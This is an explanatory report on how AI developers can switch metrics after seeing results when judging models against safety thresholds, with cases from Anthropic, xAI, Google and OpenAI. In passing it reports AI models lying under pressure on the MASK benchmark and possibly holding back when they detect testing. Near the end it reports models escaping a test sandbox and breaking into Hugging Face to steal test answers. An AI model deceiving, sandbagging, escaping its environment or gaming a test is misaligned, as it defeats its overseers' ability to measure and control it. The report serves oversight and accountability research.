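# Preventing post hoc metric switching when AI developers report against safety thresholds

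## Safety thresholds and the ways a measure can be switched

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names capabilities that could make its models dangerous and states what it will do when a model acquires them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a number of AI companies promised to publish such policies. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their core as "if-then commitments", which require the developer to respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

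That level of capability is a threshold. The developer runs evaluations to learn whether a model has reached it. These may be automated tests, laboratory trials, surveys or expert judgments. The developer then publishes its verdict in a threshold report, such as a system card or a risk report. The metric is the exact quantity it compares with the threshold. Several evaluations usually bear on one threshold, so a developer can decide after seeing the results which evaluations count, what to compare the results with, or what the threshold's wording means. Doing so without declaring the change is metric switching.

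When an AI model is close to a safety threshold, the choice of metric can determine whether the model is judged to have crossed it. This became a practical problem for developers in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Central banks have faced a similar problem for decades. They announce a target, measure their own performance against it, and have to persuade a sceptical public that they will stand by the measure when the results are bad.

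### One threshold from wording to verdict

Google has a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the uplift results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help. The wording includes no number or test, but a footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the baseline for additional harm as what would happen without generative AI.

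Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It also sets an alert threshold below the safety threshold, to flag models that might reach the safety threshold before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the safety threshold, bringing in outside experts "as needed", and writes a response plan.

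Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google applied the procedure to a November 2025 model, under an earlier version of the framework with the same CBRN wording. Google gave the model multiple-choice questions, which it treats as a weak signal because the knowledge they test is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. The model did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, but showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Its answers to open-ended questions were mostly accurate but lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Experts who tried to extract help with each stage of an attack found that the model mainly saved time compared with searching the web.

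Google also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with language models or with the internet alone. Google gives no figures from the trial, which used an older Gemini model. Outside testers rated the new model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. Google concluded from all this evidence that the new model had not reached the threshold, and describes the conclusion as a "holistic, expert-led decision".

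Google controls every step in this sequence. It writes the threshold, sets the alert, picks the outside testers (though they choose their own methods) and decides what their findings mean. If a model reaches the threshold, an "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other developers differ mainly in specifying who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to the company's leadership. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

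Outsiders can still comment afterwards. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this 2026 Anthropic model probably falls short of the chemical and biological threshold in question, but finds that Anthropic's assessment rests largely on subjective evidence and calls for independent verification. An outside reviewer can judge a verdict plausible, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer would have weighed the evidence the same way if it had pointed in the other direction.

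### How loosely the frameworks define their thresholds

Google's wording is typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, and most of those eight used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful.

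OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement required a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. How to measure a generation of models is open to dispute, but the threshold does specify a fraction, a reference year and a duration.

Some thresholds have become vaguer. In early 2025, Google's threshold for accelerating AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The September 2025 version replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", and the 2026 version keeps that phrase. Stelling and colleagues found no published justification for the change, and point out that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer revised a threshold because it learned something or weakened it for other reasons. Google's 2026 framework does have a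 section on past updates, but according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the first version published without a press release.

Two further gaps matter to anyone checking a verdict. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes frameworks that compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with people working without AI. Each model may add only a little danger over the last while the total keeps growing. The paper also notes that thresholds often don't specify whose abilities they concern. A model that doesn't help a novice may still help an expert a good deal.

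The scores need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for tying its thresholds to tests in its system cards, and they scored Anthropic's and Google's policies before both companies rewrote them in 2026. They also measured the companies against an ideal they themselves call aspirational. A more precise threshold is little improvement if it measures the wrong quantity, and the right quantity can be hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that a threshold stated as a quantity of risk measures the right thing directly but is hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are so uncertain.

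Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) offer a more modest standard in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*. A developer should first settle which decision an evaluation will inform, then work out who might do harm and how, then identify the capabilities that would make the difference, and only then set a threshold. The threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a given result exceeds it. It can be expressed in words, such as their example "high-school level", but any argument about what the words mean has to be settled before the results are in. By that standard, "additional expected harm at severe scale" is a poor threshold, though it may be a sensible description of what one fears.

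### Five ways to change a verdict after the results

An undeclared change to a measure is easier to recognize when compared with three legitimate practices. In a declared revision, the developer announces the change, explains it and reports the result under both the old and new versions. When a developer honestly uses new evidence, the conclusion may change but the measure stays the same. When a developer corrects an error, the conclusion becomes the one the original rule required.

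Tarn, a hypothetical developer, has a framework that requires stronger safeguards once a model "substantially helps novices" with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Under Tarn's plan, a laboratory trial decides whether the model crosses this threshold. It does if the completion rate among novices who use the model is at least 20 percentage points higher than among novices with a search engine. Four other evaluations serve as background. In the trial, the difference is 24 points.

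Tarn might simply emphasize another test. Its report could contain only accurate figures but open with a written examination on which the model did poorly, conclude that the threshold is not met, and put the trial in an appendix. To make this a declared revision, Tarn would have to announce that the examination now determines whether the threshold is met, explain why, and print the conclusion based on the trial next to the new one. A second, larger trial with a result of 15 points would be new evidence, so long as Tarn reported both trials. If the 24-point result turned out to belong to a different model, replacing it would be a correction, and the trial would still determine whether the threshold is met.

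Tarn could also move the cut-off to 25 points, arguing that 20 was too cautious. New research on where the danger begins can justify a new cut-off, but Tarn should then declare the revision and include the verdict at 20. The change would count as fixing an error only if the approved plan had set the cut-off at 25 all along and someone had mistyped it. Google has a provision for revising its alert thresholds. If a model reaches one, and Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold, the response plan may include updating the alert. Google announced this possibility in advance, so using the provision would not be a surprise, but the provision does not require Google to publish the old and new values.

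A developer can change the baseline without running a new test. Tarn's novices did 24 points better than people with a search engine, but only 6 points better than people using last year's model, so Tarn reports the 6. The choice of baseline also mattered in Google's table of results for Gemini 3 Pro, where the model was better at manipulating people than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. Google reported both comparisons, as a declared revision would require Tarn to do. Rerunning the control group because search engines have improved would provide new evidence on the old baseline, and rerunning it because some members had secretly used a chatbot would correct an error.

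A change in weighting is harder to catch. Suppose Tarn had instead asked a panel to give its five evaluations equal weight, and the panel, after seeing the results, discounted the trial because it had only forty participants. The panel already knew that number when it set the weights. If it had since learned that several "novices" were trained technicians, a discount would be reasonable, provided it would have applied the same discount to a reassuring result. If the panel published its new weights along with the verdict under equal weights, that would be a declared revision. If it found that someone had counted one test twice, fixing the error would be a correction. When a framework sets no weights in advance, as with a holistic judgment, there may be no written record to show that the panel changed its weighting.

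Finally, Tarn can reinterpret the threshold. The participants were biology undergraduates, and Tarn now decides that a "novice" is someone with no scientific training, so the trial did not test novices. No test, number or document has changed. Tarn could disclose the narrower definition and report the verdict under both readings. Discovering that the participants were graduate students would be new evidence, because it is a fact about the participants rather than a new definition of "novice". If the approved text had said "untrained novices" and an editor had dropped "untrained", restoring the word would correct an error.

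None of these moves requires bad faith. A team that believes its model is safe will find the reassuring test more convincing, and may be right. Real cases can also fall between the categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the actual threshold too. Google then revised its framework, describing the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro, assessed after the revision, did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better on some of the biology questions. Google announced the revision, gave its reason and kept its safeguards in place. But it did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold, so readers cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the new measure.

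### The arithmetic of choosing afterwards

Suppose a model is over a safety threshold, and each of five independent tests has a 30% chance of wrongly placing it under. The chance that all five place it over is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one places it under is about 83%. If the developer can choose the deciding test after seeing the results, it can pick any test that places the model under, so in effect it counts a model as dangerous only if all five tests place it over the threshold.

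A good result is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer chose the test after seeing the results. Suppose the tests err just as often in the other direction, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the developer named one test in advance and the model scores below the threshold on it, the reader should be 70% confident that the model is safe. If the developer picked that test from five because of its result, the reader should be only about 55% confident, because nearly every safe model would score below the threshold on at least one of the five, but so would most dangerous models.

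Real tests are rarely independent. They may use the same version of the model and the same methods of drawing out its abilities, and if those methods are weak, every score comes out too low. A model might also detect that it is being tested and hold back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes part of its CBRN assessment to this possibility. Shared causes like these make results more alike, which leaves a developer fewer distinct results to choose from. If all five tests always gave the same result, the chance of finding one under the line would fall from 83% to 30%. In an intermediate case, the tests share a single outcome half the time and vary independently otherwise, so the correlation between any two is 0.5.

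The table gives the chance that a model truly over the line receives a verdict of "under":

| How the developer reaches its verdict | Independent tests | Correlation 0.5 | Identical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any test that is under | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| Fixed rule: over if a majority of tests are over | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| Fixed rule: over if any test is over | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

Correlation between tests limits the damage from choosing which test to report, but it also reduces the protection that several tests were meant to give. In the last column, five tests give no more protection than one.

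Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from picking whichever rule suits its results, but it doesn't make the tests less noisy. The majority rule still misses a dangerous model about one time in six, even with independent tests. The "any test over" rule misses almost none, but if safe models also fail each test 30% of the time, it raises a false alarm for 83% of them, and a developer that had to restrict that many safe models would not keep the rule for long. Neither rule is correct in general, but the developer should decide which kind of mistake it would rather make before it knows which kind would suit it.

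### When a test wears out

Tests fixed in advance become saturated as models improve, meaning that models score so high on them that the results no longer distinguish safe from dangerous capability. Saturation is the main legitimate reason to replace a test, and a developer that refused to do so would soon be reporting meaningless scores.

Gemini 3 Pro provides another example, in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's main benchmark, but none of the 13 in a newer, harder set from start to finish. Google reported both figures and concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the actual threshold. It also retired its other cybersecurity evaluations because they added little to the main benchmark. The newer set left much more room to measure further progress than the old one, which had only one hard challenge left unsolved.

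From outside, saturation looks much like a crossed threshold. In both cases the model scores very high on the old test, the developer brings in a harder one, and the model is comfortably under the line again. The difference is what the old test was for. Some tests can only rule danger out. A model that fails a basic virology exam is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Once models pass routinely, the exam no longer provides reassurance, and the developer needs a better and more expensive test, such as a trial in a real laboratory. But if the developer had written that a certain score would itself mean danger, a model that reaches that score has crossed the threshold, and a harder test does not change that.

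A developer can settle most such cases beforehand by recording, for each test, whether a high score would be evidence of danger or would only mean that the test can no longer provide reassurance. Without that record, any developer whose model scores too high can say the test was saturated, and those who say so honestly have no good way to prove it.

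## Three model releases of 2025 close to a published threshold

In 2025, three developers released models close to their own published safety thresholds. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a numeric limit on dishonest answers and then released models that exceeded it. Google's Gemini 2.5 models crossed alert thresholds that Google had set below its actual safety thresholds. The companies published most of the scores, but much less about when each company decided how to interpret them.

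### Claude Opus 4 and the bioweapons-planning trial

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 combines measures against misuse with security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief could run the model without its safeguards.

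Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

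Anthropic compared the groups by dividing their scores, which gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. Within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both cut-offs.

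The trial was one of several tests, and they disagreed:

| Evaluation | Anthropic's cut-offs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons-planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | average expert score of 22.1% | above | above |
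| Bioweapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic had labelled as ruling a model in. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its concern. Both models also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which met Anthropic's cut-off. Anthropic called the test saturated and discounted the result because the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* instead uses the word for scores near the maximum, and singles out this test as not yet largely saturated. Anthropic says that most of its evaluations can only rule danger out. If this test was one of them, a high score proved little, but the card does not label it either way.

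Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action", without concluding that the model had passed the threshold. Sonnet 4 kept the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

Before the results, Anthropic had written the threshold, chosen who would make the final decision, and begun work on the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that work started in anticipation of future models, before any model required it. Anthropic probably set the numeric cut-offs before the results too, but the system card lists them beside the scores without dating them. After the results, Anthropic decided how much weight to give each test, and judged that 2.53 was close enough to 2.8 to matter and that 83% on one task did not settle the question.

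There is a strong case that Anthropic made these choices in good faith for Opus 4. It could have used the main trial to justify keeping the cheaper safeguards, but it did not. It sent its decision-makers the highest scores that any version of the model had achieved during training, and an internal team reviewed the case separately. It also published more than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven companies, and only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

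The Sonnet 4 decision is more open to suspicion. The model scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Its result in the planning trial came from an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision. That expectation may well have been right, since Deloitte's experts also found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4, but Anthropic used its discretion here to choose the option that was less burdensome for itself.

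### The change to the security requirement

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The earlier policy required protection against employees who tried to steal model weights. The new one no longer covered employees with any access to "systems that process model weights", whom Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described the change as minor and argued that theft adds little to the danger of amateurs building weapons, and that the risks from AI systems that can automate junior research work at Anthropic do not depend on theft.

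Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the release. He wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had such access, and that the exemption was large if most technical staff did. He added that the exemption could weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often get in by hacking an employee's account. He also argued that ASL-3 security had to be enough for every later model up to the next level, including models far more worth stealing than Opus 4.

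He objected mainly to the timing. The change made him suspect that Anthropic's security had met the new requirement but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaking its own policy before changing it. He had no proof, and he listed ways Anthropic could have complied throughout, such as temporary measures too expensive to keep up. He also credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its policy changes, though it had not explained why this one came so late.

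One commenter replied that late changes are not necessarily suspect. A company that does not understand a risk well beforehand may learn most as the decision approaches, and an unbiased judge could then conclude that the original requirement was too strict. The commenter conceded that a biased judge would do the same, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Greenblatt answered that people need time to comment on a policy before it takes effect, so a last-minute weakening should count against a company unless the company has a satisfactory explanation. The commenter was sympathetic and suggested a public comment period before such changes.

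The change altered what the verdict on Opus 4 required but left the verdict alone, so it was not metric switching in the strict sense. It had some features of a declared revision, since Anthropic published the new text and a reason. Anthropic could have answered Greenblatt's question by stating whether its security met the old requirement on the day of the change, but it did not. *Activating ASL3 protections* promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats". That promise fits the other reading as well as it fits the innocent one, in which Anthropic was open about a gap it had not yet closed.

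Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and its later assessments rely on comparisons between its own models. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, begins its account of the policy's evaluations with the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

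xAI took the opposite approach to Anthropic's collection of tests, and tied the risk of losing control of a model to one number. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public benchmark of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous, then asks separately what it believes, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model can therefore lower its rate by being evasive, or by having no stable belief, as well as by being honest.

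The rates that xAI's models received over the following year came from three versions of the test:

| Model | Reported in | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
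| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the same date as the framework. By then Grok 4 had been on the market for over a month, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had pointed out in July. The two documents therefore cannot show whether xAI chose 50% before or after it knew that Grok 4 scored 43%. The framework itself was late. In a February draft, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months, and it took six.

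In the limit's first test, xAI released a model that exceeded it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework, and the critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* drew attention to the model's rate of 71.9%. The model was built for programming, where honesty in conversation may matter less, but the limit as written had no exception for programming models.

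Grok 4 Fast could pass or fail depending on whether its reasoning was switched on, and the framework did not specify which setting counted. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that users can switch reasoning off to get faster answers. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for its cloud customers, gives a rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

Grok 4.1 narrowly passed in both settings. If one treats the 1,000 questions as a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, a measured rate of 49% is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 52%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that honesty training reduced the rate at which the model lies. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but both settings did worse than Grok 4, which is listed at 43% in the same table.

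The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, also affects the results. xAI found that telling Grok 4 in its system prompt to be honest sharply reduced deception, and it built such an instruction into the product. *The MASK Benchmark* had already reported that an explicit instruction improved honesty by about 12%, although models still lied in many cases. A developer with a model slightly over the limit could therefore get under it by rewording the system prompt. The improvement is real if customers use the model with the same prompt, but a business that writes its own may not get it.

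Because xAI published a single numerical limit based only on MASK, it could not quietly give more weight to another test or raise the limit without leaving a trace. Anyone with the framework and the model cards could see that a model had failed, but publication did not make xAI act on the failure. A published limit also does not protect against a poor choice of test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit itself is lenient, since it lets a model lie on 49% of the questions. Finally, a developer can train a model on a benchmark whose questions are public, which would improve the score more than the behaviour.

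The meaning of the number also depends on the test staying the same. xAI (2025) renewed its framework in December with the limit unchanged. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the next April, reported 27% on a "modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. It listed this figure beside 43% for Grok 4, which was also Grok 4's score on the original test. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's score or xAI compared results from two different tests.

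The framework xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 no longer mentions MASK or the 50% limit. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Six weeks later, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 introduced MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. xAI published no scores under the old grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to below 2% comes from the models and how much from the grading. Even on MASK-Rectified, Grok 4.6 lied almost three times as often as Grok 4.5.

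xAI fixed a benchmark and a limit in advance, at least for the models after Grok 4. It did not specify the setting, the instructions or what would happen if a model failed, and it later changed the test and dropped the limit.

There is a decent case that xAI acted in good faith. A model that plays a liar because someone asked it to is not deceiving anyone, so the new grading probably measures dishonesty better, and xAI disclosed the change in a footnote. xAI also had no pressing need to remove the limit, since Grok 4.20 had scored well below it, and it changed the grading only after the limit was gone. The main reason for suspicion is that in 2025 xAI released two models with dishonesty rates above 50% in at least one setting, despite the limit. After that, xAI had little to lose by removing the limit, because few outsiders could have expected xAI to enforce it.

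### Google's alert thresholds

Google calls its safety thresholds critical capability levels. Crossing the alert threshold below one of them only triggers the closer assessment described earlier.

Two models in the Gemini 2.5 family crossed an alert in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cybersecurity alert, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length before answering, crossed the alert for CBRN weapons. Google could not rule out that this model had reached the critical level, just as Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold.

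Before it tested Deep Think, Google had described the critical level in words, set an alert and committed to a response if a model crossed it. It had no formula for deciding whether a model that reached the alert had also reached the critical level, so that decision depended on experts' judgment of the evidence. Google also recalibrated the framework after a model had reached the alert, and Gemini 3 Pro later stayed below the CBRN alert.

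An early-warning system should produce some false alarms, but a developer that never adjusted an oversensitive one would soon start to ignore it. Google kept Deep Think's safeguards in place after the revision, and the expert testing of Gemini 3 Pro gives some independent support for that model's lower verdict.

The order of events still gives reason for doubt, because Google decided that its measure needed recalibrating just after a model had done badly on it. Google could have resolved much of the doubt by applying the revised alert to Deep Think's existing results. If Deep Think still crossed it, the recalibration would not explain why Gemini 3 Pro did not. If Deep Think now fell below it, readers would know that the change of measure was enough to stop a model from triggering the alert.

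Google still uses alert thresholds in late 2026. Under the current framework's provision for updating them, a recalibration like the one in 2025 would follow a rule announced in advance, but Google would still judge whether the conditions for recalibrating had been met.

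## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and the rewriting of its framework, 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI was in much the same position as Google a year earlier. One of its models had come close to a threshold, and OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework that contained it. Unlike Google, it then declared that the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, before publishing a new version. Six months earlier, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of something closer to metric switching, in a dispute over a less capable model and one line of the same framework.

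### The thresholds and who applies them

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. The second version has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". According to OpenAI, a model might do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

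A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given "only a high level desired goal".

For a model rated High, OpenAI requires tighter security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the framework described such measures only for the High level, so there was no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the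 framework again before any model became Critical.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The decision about whether it has reached the threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group's advice does not bind the company's leadership. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who apply the thresholds can also rewrite them.

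OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, written in advance, that lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. The clause does not change the thresholds. Rivals can also affect the outcome less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment.

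The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold "extremely high". It also pointed out that a model could help human attackers enormously before it automated anything.

OpenAI was fairly open about its 2025 revision, listing twelve key changes and explaining the main ones. The change that drew attention was that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

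A less noticed change became important later. The first version had tracked "model autonomy" as a separate danger. The second split it up and moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of research topics. OpenAI said its analysis of that danger was not yet mature enough for full tracking.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

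On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out.

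The margin may have been thin. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, though if this benchmark decided the matter, it could easily have called the two models equivalent and kept the lower one.

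The dispute was about what a High rating required. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their work or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the allegation had legal weight because a California requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks had taken effect in January.

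The disputed words are in two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The column describing the risk mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI treated the phrase about autonomy as a condition on the safeguards, so a High model would need them only if it could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

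OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

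OpenAI's reading has some basis. The risk column explains why the safeguards exist, and a model that cannot act for long on its own is less able to escape control. But an appendix to the framework supports a different reading, in which a model's lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the misalignment requirement and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. The appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims by which OpenAI can show that it has met the requirement, and it names evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence.

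OpenAI's evidence was weak by that standard. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. It had made a safeguard depend on a capability that, a year earlier, it had considered too poorly understood to track.

Of the five ways to change a verdict, this most resembles reinterpretation, though OpenAI reinterpreted the consequence of crossing the threshold rather than the threshold itself. OpenAI disclosed its reading, which counts in its favour, but it did so in the same document as the High rating, when it already knew which reading would let it avoid the extra safeguards. A clarification published in 2025 would have been more credible.

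The complaint appears to have produced no public ruling. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's own later account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, places the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The dispute returned in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, argued that such models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the missing safeguards were.

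*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts went further and said the models appeared to be Critical. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold supported the experts, but he thought the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute. If OpenAI read the phrase literally, a model that had exploited only some kinds of flaw would not qualify. OpenAI has since confirmed that it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Its posts about Astra, the next model to approach the threshold, give no rating for the unreleased system.

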